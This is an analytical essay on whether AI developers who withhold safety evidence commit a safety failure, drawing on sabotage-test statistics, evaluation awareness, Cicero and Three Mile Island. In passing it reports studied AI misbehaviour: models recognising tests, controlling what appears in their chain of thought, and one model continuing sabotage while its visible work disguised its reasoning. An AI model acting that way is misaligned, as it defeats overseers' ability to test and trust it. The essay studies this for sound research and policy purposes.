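# Whether withholding evidence that an AI system is safe is itself a safety failure

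## Evidence of a safety property, and what it means to withhold it

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them before release and publish part of what they learn. Arguments about the unpublished part usually concern bad news, such as dangerous abilities or failed safeguards. But a developer may also withhold evidence that a system is safe in some respect, or a way of making systems safer. Other people then choose which systems to use, write rules and train their own models without that knowledge. Whether this is a safety failure, another kind of fault or no fault at all depends first on what the developer withholds and from whom.

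A *safety property* is a feature of an AI system that lowers the chance or severity of harm. One such property is the lack of a dangerous capability. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones, partly because persistent weaknesses limit how well it can stand in for scarce human experts. Another safety property is resistance to misuse, which a model has to the degree that users cannot get harmful help from it, for instance with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around its refusals. OpenAI claims progress on this property, saying that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from human attackers hired to test it.

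Reasoning that humans can monitor is a less obvious case. Many current models write out intermediate steps, their chain of thought, before they answer or act, and a person or a second program can check those steps for problems. This protects people only while the written steps reflect what drives the model's behaviour. *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that OpenAI found Astra resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessor but had also become better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. A model can therefore improve on one safety property while getting worse on another. Gains can also be lost in later versions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses OpenAI's account of the next versions, in which the company reports regressions in jailbreak resistance that led it to adjust what the models refuse. A finding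 about a safety property applies to a particular version of a system and can be out of date within months.

Developers present such findings mainly in *system cards*. A typical one, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), describes itself as a detailed report of the company's work to understand and reduce the model's risks. A *safety case* is more demanding, as it is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965, and criticises how AI researchers have borrowed it. In the older industries, the argument covers the whole life of the system, including the design decisions that made it safe. AI safety cases tend to start with a finished model and tests in which nothing bad happened.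 If this criticism is right, passing tests is not enough to show that a model is safe, and the evidence should include how the developer made it safe.

### Result, method and test materials

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would sabotage safety research. It runs 3,000 independent trials in which the model works as a research assistant inside an AI company, on a task it could quietly do badly on purpose. The developer sees no sabotage in any of them. It also has the test set and a training method it believes produced the good behaviour.

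It therefore holds a *result* (no sabotage in 3,000 trials of this model), a *method* (the training technique) and *test materials* (the scenarios, the code that runs them, the scoring rules and any threshold the developer set for passing). In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, a position paper addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) stress the gap between a reported result and the materials a reader would need to check it, and they list what is typically missing for several types of claim. They also separate descriptive claims from normative ones. "No sabotage in 3,000 trials" is descriptive, while "safe enough to deploy as a research assistant" is normative and needs much more support.

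The case for publishing the result differs from the case for publishing the method. The result matters to customers, regulators and the company's own staff, who are making decisions about this model. It fits into a paragraph and gives a rival almost nothing to build with. The method matters to people making decisions about other models, because another developer could train with it. Publishing the method would probably bring most of the possible safety benefit and most of the commercial cost. Some methods are also *dual-use*, meaning they help build stronger systems or cause harm, as well as make systems safer.

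Test materials matter to anyone deciding whether to believe the result. But if they are published, later models may train on them, and a good score would then mean little. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, therefore proposes that independent bodies maintain test sets under controlled access. Publishing the prompts from weapons tests is also a risk because the prompts themselves may be hazardous.

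The clean run is also much better evidence about the model than about the training technique. To show that the technique caused the result, the developer would need to run the same trials on a similar model that did not receive the training.

### What the clean run establishes

If the true rate of sabotage per trial is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 independent trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%. Solving for *p* gives 0.0998%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same bound, here 3/3,000 or 0.1%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Medical researchers call this shortcut the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30 in which no patient suffered the harm in question.

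The 95% means that a model that sabotages one task in a thousand would show no sabotage in this test about one time in twenty. This is different from a 95% probability that this model's rate is below one in a thousand, which would also depend on how likely sabotage seemed beforehand. A rate of 0.1% is also not obviously small, since it would allow about a thousand acts of sabotage over a million similar tasks.

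The same run of 3,000 trials is weak evidence about rarer failures. If the true rate were 0.01%, the developer would see no failures 74% of the time, and Kaur calculates that meeting the 5% standard at that rate would take 29,956 trials. Kaur also measures evidence by how far it should shift belief between two hypotheses. On that measure, 3,000 clean trials favour a rate of 0.05% over a rate of 0.1% by a factor of about 4.5, which is useful but hardly decisive.

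The arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and that the graders catch all sabotage. Suppose the 3,000 trials were 300 scenarios run ten times each, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same scenario. The standard correction, which Kaur offers as an approximation, divides the number of trials by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. That leaves the equivalent of about 1,580 independent trials and raises the bound to about 0.19%. If the graders miss half of all sabotage, the bound on actual sabotage doubles. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises the same concern about drug studies, where interpreting a count of zero requires knowing how thorough the methods of detection were. An outsider could check either assumption with the test materials, but not from the result alone.

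### If the model recognises the test

Even if the trials are independent and the graders perfect, the 0.1% bound applies only to the situations in the test. To extend it to real use, the developer has to assume that the model behaves the same way there. Kaur shows that without some assumption of this kind, a clean test places no upper limit on the rate of harm in deployment.

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is the most worrying way for the assumption to fail. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) formalizes this with a model that computes an internal yes-or-no variable from its input. The model's outputs match those of a safe model unless the variable is on. If the cues that turn it on are rare in tests and common in deployment, querying the model in tests reveals little about how it will behave in deployment.

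Suppose the model in the example behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and recognises nine tests in ten. Then only 300 of the trials bear on how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, and the bound on that behaviour rises to 3/300, or 1%. If it recognises every test, the trials give no bound, even if there are 30,000 of them.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a real programme close to the example, in which the British government's AI Security Institute tested four Anthropic models. All four could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from real deployment data when asked to. An earlier round suggests why. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a test environment so realistic that models did little better than chance at telling ordinary coding tasks in it from real ones. The sabotage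 scenarios were still recognisable because the tasks themselves were unusually sensitive, a problem that a more realistic environment does not fix.

The problem is also hard to measure. Testers often count how frequently a model mentions that it might be in a test, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concedes that a model's silence is no evidence that it hasn't noticed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports at least three traits in open models that are only weakly related, so a low score on one gives limited reassurance about the others. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers it possible that its models recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

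The 3,000 trials still have value. A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it, and Souly and colleagues saw models raise the possibility of a test and then carry on with the task. They also point out that if real tasks of the same kind would arouse the same suspicion, the test still represents deployment fairly well. Testers can narrow the gap between tests and deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes simulated deployments in which three measures of GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness came within 2.6 times their levels in real use, much closer than in handcrafted tests. But the developer's result is only as strong as its evidence on how often the model recognises the scenarios as tests. If the developer has measured this, it should report the measurement with the result, since "0 in 3,000" alone may mislead.

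### Evidence of safety and evidence of danger

Evidence of safety lowers a reasonable person's estimate of the harm a system will do, and evidence of danger raises it. Often a test result is not simply one or the other, because whether it counts for or against safety depends on which alternatives are being compared. Suppose a model gives one harmful response in a test of 520 prompts. If the alternatives are harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, then by Kaur's formula the result favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly seven, since a 1% rate would have produced about five harmful responses. If the alternatives are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result favours the higher rate by a factor of about 1.5.

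A testing programme can produce both reassuring and worrying results. UK AISI found no spontaneous sabotage by any of the four models in its suite of 297 scenarios. When it placed the models in the middle of sabotage that had already begun, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and never for Opus 4.7. In cases where the earlier steps included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, the model's visible work disguised what its reasoning contained 65% of the time. A developer that published only the first finding would be practising *selective disclosure*, which means publishing some of the relevant evidence and withholding the rest. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that overall risk was low but also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes.

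The two kinds of evidence are even harder to separate for the developer in the example. The best evidence that its training method works would be that a similar model without the training does sabotage research. That finding would also be evidence that the second model, which the company may already be selling, is dangerous.

### Forms of withholding

Withholding evidence means knowingly keeping it from people whose decisions it bears on. In the simplest case, the developer never mentions the trials. Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence how common this is. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay that gathers accounts from current and former staff of AI companies, cites a former OpenAI employee who wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished, and an OpenAI researcher who said that most of its research on existential risk is published. Both accounts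 are anecdotal, and they could both be true.

Delaying publication is a milder form of withholding, though it can still do harm. The same essay cites a *Financial Times* report from April 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Six months may matter little for a method that will still be useful afterwards, but a safety result about a particular model can stop being useful in that time if a newer version replaces the model.

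A developer can also publish a summary without the test materials, which leaves readers unable to tell what a reported number counts. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four prompts out of 328. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card does not state how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that users face.

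Redaction removes passages from a document that the developer publishes. Its advantage is that readers can see that something is missing and ask about it. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that key sections of the risk report on Mythos Preview remain redacted, in what they consider the most cooperative disclosure regime now observable. Under *controlled disclosure*, a developer shows evidence to chosen parties, such as a regulator or an auditor, without publishing it.

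Much unpublished safety work fits none of these descriptions. Writing a good paper takes a long time, researchers have other things to do, and people who make a series of small engineering improvements may never think of them as a paper. *On closed-door AI safety research* reserves the term "safety hoarding" for work that a company holds back for commercial gain, and its author thinks that ordinary causes such as lack of time probably explain most of the backlog. Leaving work in the backlog counts as withholding, whatever the motive, only once somebody at the company has recognised that outsiders' decisions depend on it and the company still does not release it.

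Lack of time is also a better excuse for withholding some kinds of evidence than others. The developer might need months to turn the training method into something another company could use, and perhaps weeks to clean up the test set for outsiders. But it already has the number of trials, the number of failures and the bound, and could publish them all in an afternoon.

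## Whether an omission can be a safety failure

Suppose the developer in the example withholds its clean run of 3,000 trials, its training method and its test materials. It hasn't lied, and its own model is as safe as before. Withholding the evidence could still be a safety failure, because people can fail by omission. A lifeguard who does nothing while a swimmer drowns has failed, and so has a nurse who leaves a patient's allergy out of the notes. In both cases the person's job included the act they omitted. Much of the dispute about withholding is over whether a developer's job includes sharing safety evidence.

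### Harm, process and duty

People use "safety failure" to mean at least three things: harm that occurs, a defect in the process meant to prevent harm, and a breach of a duty of care.

If "safety failure" refers to harm, an omission counts when the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose a developer doesn't publish a training method, a rival trains a model without it, the model sabotages a safety test, and a dangerous product goes on sale as a result. Withholding the method contributed to the harm if the rival would have used it and it would have worked. If the rival would have ignored the method, withholding it made no difference, however bad the developer's reasons were.

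A hospital with no way for staff to report mistakes has a defective process even in a week without mistakes. A developer with no procedure for deciding which of its findings outsiders need has a similar defect, even if no harm has resulted. But the defect can also lie in the industry's arrangements. Six companies could each have sound internal procedures while the industry has no reliable way to move a safety method from one company to another. It would be unfair to blame that entirely on the company that discovered the method.

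A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harm to people whom one's conduct foreseeably affects. The duty can come from law, a professional role, a promise or ordinary morality. If a developer promises its customers every result from a certain kind of test and then withholds one, it has breached a duty even if the result was trivial.

An omission can be a safety failure in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose the developer reviews its method carefully, finds good grounds to think that criminals could use it, and keeps it private. A rival then has an accident that the method would have prevented. The withholding contributed to harm, but the process worked as it should and the developer breached no duty. Now suppose instead that the developer forgot about the method, and the rival invented it independently before anything went wrong. The process was defective,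 but no harm occurred. The argument that follows is mainly about duty, because a breach of duty is what would justify blaming the developer.

### The argument and its premises

The case for calling withholding a failure needs four premises:

1. Other people face decisions that the evidence would change.
2. The developer knows this.
3. Disclosing the evidence would lower expected harm on balance.
4. Disclosing it would not cost the developer too much.

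If all four premises are true, the developer knowingly fails to prevent harm that it could prevent without unreasonable sacrifice. Concluding that it has breached a duty also requires accepting that people and companies should prevent serious harm to strangers when they can do so without such sacrifice. Someone who thinks a company owes strangers nothing beyond not injuring them can accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion.

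Evidence that a model is safe may not change a decision. A customer who already planned to buy the model will still buy it after seeing that a test found no safety problems. If the result stays private, a customer who was avoiding the model loses a useful product, and a regulator may spend time on unnecessary tests. In general, people who don't see such evidence are too careful, which wastes their time and money more often than it makes them less safe. But withholding the evidence can reduce safety if the cautious customer chooses a more dangerous model instead, or if the regulator's few testers spend a month on the safe system and miss a problem elsewhere.

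The premise is more plausible for methods, since a rival without the method may build a worse model. Even then, the rival may not want the method. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that some safety techniques may be too expensive for the company that invented them to use in its own products. But the argument requires only a real chance that someone will act. Publishing a method gives a rival's customers and regulators something specific to ask for, which may raise that chance.

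A company does not know things the way a person does. A researcher may know that the method works, a manager may know that a competitor has the same problem, and the lawyer who approves publications may know neither. If the duty depends on knowledge, a company could also benefit from not looking. I think the best reply is to ask what the company did once a staff member had connected these facts and told somebody with the authority to act. From then on, it cannot plead ignorance. If the company has made sure that nobody ever connects them, it has not withheld evidence in the sense used here, but its process is defective.

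The objection to the third premise is that safety work can also do damage. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, describe one version of this problem, safety-capability entanglement, in which some safety measures also advance what systems can do and others require advanced capabilities to work. A much-debated example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Researchers intended it to make models follow human wishes, but it also made chatbots profitable, and the profits paid for more powerful systems. *On closed-door AI safety research* adds that secrecy may force each company to build its own safety team, which might then understand its methods better. This point is weak, because a company that spends a year reinventing a method may run less safe models during that year. Entanglement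 is a serious problem, but it is a reason to weigh the benefits and harms of each method separately rather than to withhold safety work in general.

The fourth premise faces an economic objection. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a company pays the full cost of safety measures while most of the benefit goes to others, so markets may provide too little safety. If the company must also give away whatever it discovers, it has even less reason to investigate. The premise allows for this by excluding disclosures that cost too much, but "too much" is vague, and a company will be tempted to set the limit low.

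### When publishing a method helps

Suppose five rivals each face a 2% yearly risk of a serious incident, and the developer's method would cut that to 1% for any rival that adopts it. If each rival has a 40% chance of adopting the method once it is published, two will adopt it on average, and the total risk across the five will fall by 2 percentage points. Suppose publication also adds 0.5 points by helping people who want to misuse AI. Publication then lowers the total from 10 points to 8.5, so the expected number of incidents falls from 0.1 a year to 0.085.

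If each rival adopts with a probability of only 0.05, the reduction is 0.25 points, which is smaller than the added misuse. The reduction exceeds the added misuse only when the adoption probability is above 0.1.

| Chance that each rival adopts | Reduction in total risk (points) | Added misuse risk (points) | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
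| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.25 |

All these numbers are invented, and a real developer would have to guess most of them. The adoption probability is especially easy to get wrong, because only the extra adoption that publication causes counts. If each rival had a 0.3 chance of finding and using the method anyway, publication raises adoption from 0.3 to 0.4, and the benefit only just offsets the harm from misuse.

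The calculation also treats all incidents as equally bad. At an adoption probability of 0.4, the case for publishing disappears if the typical misuse incident is four times as harmful as the typical accident. If no rivals adopt the method, publishing it only leads to misuse. The chance that none of them adopts it is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, if they decide independently, and 60% if they all follow the same industry leader, even though the average reduction is 2 points in both cases.

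A developer can change some of these quantities. It could make adoption easier by releasing working code and test materials with the method, or it could show the method only to the five rivals. If limiting access this way avoided nearly all the misuse, sharing would help even at an adoption probability of 0.05. So even where the table shows that publication would do net harm, that doesn't mean the developer should tell nobody.

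The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much cost is too much. If an incident does $1 billion of harm, reducing its annual probability by 1.5 percentage points is worth $15 million a year. That would easily justify $2 million in lost sales, but it would be hard to demand that the developer lose $500 million. If an incident could kill thousands of people, the developer would have to accept far larger losses.

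### The grain merchant

The argument has an ancient parallel in Cicero's treatise on duties, *De Officiis* (44 BC). A merchant bringing grain from Alexandria to Rhodes during a famine has passed other grain ships headed there. The Rhodians don't know these ships are coming, so if he keeps quiet, he can sell at famine prices. Cicero has two Stoic philosophers argue over what an honest man would do. Antipater says that the seller should tell buyers everything he knows. His teacher, Diogenes of Babylon, says that the seller must declare any defects the law requires him to and must not misrepresent anything, but may otherwise get the best price he can.

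Like the developer with its clean run, the merchant withholds good news. Diogenes defends him by distinguishing concealment from silence. Diogenes says that he isn't telling his listeners the nature of the gods either, though knowing that would be worth more to them than knowing the price of wheat. Čelkytė, in *Economic Thought in Ancient Greece* (2024), explains the same difference between the Latin verbs *celare*, to hide something on purpose, and *tacere*, to say nothing when one could speak.

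Cicero accepts the distinction but decides against the merchant. He defines concealment as trying, for one's own profit, to keep others from learning something they have an interest in knowing. By that standard, a company that embargoes a safety method to stay ahead of competitors is concealing it. A company whose researchers have not had time to write the method up is only silent, and one that withholds it for fear of misuse is not acting for profit.

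The four premises contain no such test of motive, so the two approaches can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a company knows that others need a valuable and harmless method but doesn't share it, out of laziness. On Cicero's definition this is not concealment, but the four premises imply that it is wrong. Cicero's question about profit seems the right one for judging the company's character, but the company's motive doesn't change the risk people face from other companies' models.

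Diogenes also objects that if human fellowship means sharing everything, there can be no private property and nobody can sell anything. This objection has some force against a duty to publish methods. The merchant who reveals the coming ships still has his grain to sell, and loses only the extra profit from the Rhodians' ignorance. Similarly, a developer that publishes its clean run still has its model to sell. Publishing its method is closer to handing out the grain, because the developer gives away something it made.

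Čelkytė complicates the case against the merchant by noting that sea traders usually sold to small local dealers, so a lower price at the harbour might not have reached the people of Rhodes. Similarly, other companies have to use a safety method before it protects anyone. Čelkytė also reports that the philosopher Julia Annas suggested Diogenes and Antipater were discussing different topics. If one was asking what a seller may be made to disclose and the other what a good person would disclose, both could be right. A developer could likewise meet all its legal duties and still act badly.

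### Easy rescue and the duty to publish results

The duty of easy rescue is the principle that people ought to save others from serious harm when they can do so with little sacrifice. Antipater appeals to a related idea in discussing a man who sells a house without mentioning that it is likely to collapse. He says that letting the buyer rush into the mistake is worse than refusing to show a traveller the way, because it deliberately leads the buyer astray. He evidently thinks that refusing to help is also a fault, though a smaller one.

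This principle is a reply to a developer that says a rival's unsafe model is the rival's problem. A passer-by should pull a child out of a pond even if somebody else left the gate open, and most of the people at risk from the rival's model are outside the rival company. But the passer-by can see the child, can expect the rescue to work and will suffer little more than wet clothes. The developer cannot identify the people it would protect, and it can protect them only if another company cooperates. It may also face the same demand with each new discovery, so that small burdens add up to a large one.

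The low odds of success do not remove the duty. Someone who notices a loose railing on a bridge should report it, even though most people who cross would never lean on it. The greater difficulty is that sharing the training method, which might prevent serious harm, would also require a large sacrifice. The duty of easy rescue therefore applies best to findings that are useful for preventing harm and require little sacrifice to share, such as a simple fix for a fault in several companies' models.

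Medical researchers have a more specific duty. Under the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964, last revised October 2024), they must make the results of studies on human participants publicly available, including negative and inconclusive results. This duty comes with the role, so it applies even if nobody has established that someone's decision depends on the result, and the first two premises are not needed.

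How far this carries over to AI depends on the reason for it. One reason is that participants in medical research accept risks to produce knowledge, and withholding the results wastes their contribution. That reason hardly applies to the 3,000 sabotage trials, which put no patients at risk. Another reason, which applies fully to AI, is that doctors who see only the favourable studies will think a treatment is better than it is. If a company ran the same 3,000 trials on each of twenty models that sabotage one task in a thousand, it would expect about one model to show no sabotage. A report of only that model's result could be entirely true and still mislead readers.

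The Helsinki duty is therefore a good model for reporting *all* the results of a testing programme but a poor one for releasing methods, since a company that reports every trial of a drug does not have to teach its competitors how to make it.

### The warning after Davis-Besse

On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant near Toledo, Ohio. Cooling water escaped and the pressure in the reactor fell, but the water level rose in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the pressure. The operators apparently trusted that level and shut off the emergency water injection while the reactor was still losing water. The incident had no serious consequences because the plant was running at only 9% power and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

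Bert Dunn, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, saw how much of this was luck. In *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, a memo to the company's licensing manager, Dunn (1978) warned that the same mistake at full power could well have uncovered the reactor core and damaged the fuel. He recommended that operators stop the injection only if another system had been supplying more water for about ten minutes, or if pressure and temperature had both returned to normal operating conditions. He called the matter very serious and asked for prompt correction.

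No new instructions reached the operators of other plants. On March 28, 1979, more than a year after the memo, a relief valve stuck open in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators, worried by the high level in the pressurizer, cut the injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that even with the valve open, the core would have escaped damage if they had not cut the injection. It concluded that Dunn's warning "fell between the cracks" and could have prevented the accident if heeded.

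All four premises look true here. Operators faced a decision that the warning would have changed. The company had the warning in writing. Telling plant operators when to leave the water on would not have helped anyone do harm. Sending the instructions would have cost very little compared with the accident, whose cost the commission estimated at $1 billion or more.

Whether disclosure would have worked is still a judgement about events that did not happen. Denton (1980), then head of reactor regulation at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), considered the question in *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*. He called his answer highly subjective, but thought that his office would have alerted the plants and that a year would have been enough to avoid most of the consequences. He added that the office would have given the information much lower priority without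 an endorsement from the manufacturer or a power company. Earlier drafts of the memo went further, concluding that without such an endorsement the office would have moved too slowly to prevent the accident or make it much less severe.

Denton may have been too optimistic. According to the President's Commission, an NRC official had warned of this kind of operator error in January 1978, and the agency had also received an engineer's analysis of the misleading water level. It passed neither on to the power companies. Telling the regulator might therefore not have been enough, which gave Babcock & Wilcox more reason to tell the operators directly. For AI developers, the lesson is that the chance of adoption depends partly on who receives the evidence and who vouches for it.

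The case also shows why it helps to separate harm, process and duty. In 1977 the process was already defective, although Davis-Besse escaped serious harm. The President's Commission described a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised and studied safety issues but did not resolve them or tell those who most needed to know. The harm came in 1979 and was mainly a wrecked reactor and severe but short-lived mental distress, since the commission expected the released radiation to have a negligible effect on physical health. Whether the company had also broken a federal reporting rule by not passing on its analyses was a separate question, which one of the NRC's commissioners put to the staff.

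However, Babcock & Wilcox failed to pass on evidence of a hazard and its remedy, not evidence that the reactor was safe. The remedy resembles an AI developer's training method, because both could prevent accidents at plants or companies that lack them. But Babcock & Wilcox had supplied the reactors and helped train the operators at Three Mile Island, so it had a responsibility to those plants that an AI developer does not have to its rivals' customers. The case strongly supports a duty to warn one's own customers, moderately supports a duty to share remedies more widely, and gives almost no support to a duty to publish reassuring results.

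If anything, the accident at Three Mile Island suggests some caution about reassuring results. The President's Commission thought that years of operation without evidence of injury to the public had turned a belief that nuclear plants were safe enough into a conviction. In its view, this helped explain why people did not take steps that could have prevented the accident. An AI company's customers could make the same mistake with a result of "0 in 3,000" and stop checking the model's work. Publishing the result would then raise the risk of harm, even though it gave nothing useful to criminals or competitors. The developer can reduce this danger by stating what the trials did not cover.

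## What outsiders can infer from a developer's silence

If a developer doesn't publish the result of a sabotage test its model passed, customers may infer that the model probably failed the test or never took it, since a company with a passing result would surely advertise it. This inference is reliable only if outsiders can check the evidence, publishing it has no downside for the company, and everyone knows that the company has it. If these conditions always held, silence would mostly hurt the silent company, and there would be little need for a duty to disclose.

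### When proof is free

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, but may say as little as he likes. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". Since buyers assume the worst that fits what they hear, the seller does best to tell them the exact number.

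Suppose that AI companies have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that customers pay an amount equal to the score they expect. Each company knows its score and can prove it for free. If every company stays silent, customers expect the average, 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. Once those companies have published, the average among the silent ones is 25, so the companies between 25 and 50 gain by publishing too. The average then drops to 12.5, and the process repeats until only a company with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this *unravelling*.

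Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal any of several pieces of data but not misreport them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman discloses everything. Milgrom points out that this assumes a lot, because the buyer must be able to verify both the data and a statement like "I have reported everything I know".

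The ban on lying is also a strong assumption. Grossman contrasts the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can count, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can easily check. A customer who has neither the test materials nor a trusted auditor's report cannot check a result like "no sabotage in 3,000 trials", even though it is a number, and a dishonest company could make the same claim. So a developer that publishes its result but withholds its test materials may get little credit for the result, even from customers who reason perfectly.

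Outsiders may also be unable to read everything a developer could report. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable items. A sensible buyer then assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item reported. Suppose a developer runs twenty safety tests whose scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 100, and its customers will read only about five. The developer reports the best five, which will average about 86, while the other fifteen will average about 38. Customers who know that there were twenty tests can allow for the selection. Those who think there were only five will badly overestimate the model's safety, even though the reported scores are accurate.

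Grossman suggests that a warranty can serve the same purpose as disclosure when quality is hard to prove. A car maker may be unable to show that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers should be suspicious of a maker that offers less than full cover. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate customers for any sabotage by its model. However, customers might never notice that a model had sabotaged research, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Warranties are therefore most useful for frequent, visible failures, which customers can learn about in other ways.

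### When disclosure is costly

Grossman warned that his theorem fails if disclosure is costly. Suppose publishing costs each company an amount *c*, measured in the same units as the score, so a company with a score of *s* gets *s* − *c* if it publishes. If all companies below some threshold *t* stay silent, customers expect a silent company to score *t*/2, the average of that group, and pay accordingly. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well whether or not it publishes, so *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

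If publishing costs 10, companies scoring below 20 stay silent and customers pay them 10. A company scoring 19 would keep only 9 if it published. If publishing costs 40, the threshold is 80. Even a company scoring 79 stays silent, because it would keep 39 if it published and receives 40 if it doesn't. If publishing costs more than 50, no company publishes.

| Cost of publishing | Companies that stay silent | Score customers expect from silence | Share of silent companies scoring below 20 |
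|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Below 20 | 10 | 100% |
| 25 | Below 50 | 25 | 40% |
| 40 | Below 80 | 40 | 25% |

When the cost is 40, customers pay the same for a model that scores 5 as for one that scores 79. A company that improves its score from 20 to 70 therefore earns nothing more from its customers, whereas at a cost of 10 the same improvement would raise its income from 10 to 60. The high cost makes safety harder to see and removes much of the commercial reason to provide it.

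Suppose a regulator can inspect only a few companies and wants to find those scoring below 20. If publishing costs 10, every silent company scores below 20, but if it costs 40, three out of four silent companies the regulator inspects will score 20 or more.

Outsiders should be more suspicious of a developer's silence when it would lose little by speaking. A developer that won't say how many trials it ran, or how many its model failed, deserves more suspicion than one that won't explain a training method its competitors could copy. But outsiders often don't know how much a developer would lose, and a developer with bad results has a strong reason to exaggerate the loss.

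More sources of information don't necessarily solve the problem. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that under some conditions, when disclosure is costly, each party reveals less if it expects others to reveal more. A company that expects an independent tester to correct its customers' low opinion of it has less reason to pay to correct that opinion itself. An additional source can even leave the customers worse off. This possibility in a theoretical model doesn't show that independent testing of AI systems is harmful, but an estimate of the benefits of such testing should allow for some loss of voluntary disclosure.

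### When outsiders do not know who has evidence

The argument so far assumes that every company knows its own score, but a real company may be silent because it never ran the test. The accounting theorist Ronald Dye analysed this kind of uncertainty in 1985, and it prevents full unravelling even if publishing is free.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* explains the idea with a seller whose test of a product is occasionally inconclusive. The seller reports a good result but keeps quiet about a bad one, so buyers cannot tell whether silence means the result was bad or the test was inconclusive. They therefore think somewhat better of a bad product than they should.

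Suppose half of the AI companies have tested their models and half haven't, and nobody outside can tell which are which. The untested companies have an average score of 50. Tested companies stay silent if their scores are below *t*, so they add a fraction *t*/200 of all companies to the silent group, with an average score of *t*/2. The score that customers should expect from a silent company is

(0.5 × 50 + (*t*/200) × (*t*/2)) ÷ (0.5 + *t*/200).

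A tested company with a score at the threshold *t* does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this expression must equal *t*. Rearranging gives *t*² + 200*t* − 10,000 = 0, and the positive solution is about 41.4. Tested companies that score below about 41 therefore stay silent, and customers expect a score of about 41 from any company that says nothing.

Customers expect a silent company to score 41. About 29% of the silent companies are hiding a result, and these average 21, so customers overrate them by about 20 points. The rest are untested and average 50, so customers underrate them by about 9 points. The expectation of 41 is still correct on average for the silent companies as a group, and customers have no way to improve on it.

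The threshold depends on how many companies haven't tested. It drops to 24 if only 10% haven't and to 9 if only 1% haven't, so silence should become more damning as testing becomes normal in an industry. A cost of publishing raises the threshold. If half of the companies are untested and publishing costs 10, tested companies below about 52 stay silent, compared with 41 if publishing is free and 20 if it costs 10 but every company has tested.

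Uncertainty about who has tested gives a developer with a very good result little reason to stay silent. The developer with no sabotage in 3,000 trials would presumably be near the top of the scale, and in Dye's case a company near the top always publishes. If the developer stays silent, the explanation is probably some disadvantage of publishing, or the ordinary lack of time that *On closed-door AI safety research* describes.

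### Whether people are sceptical enough

Unravelling also depends on customers assuming the worst about a silent company, and people may be more trusting than that. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory test of this. In the experiment, one player had private information and chose whether to disclose it to another player, who then had to act. The researchers also asked the players about their beliefs.

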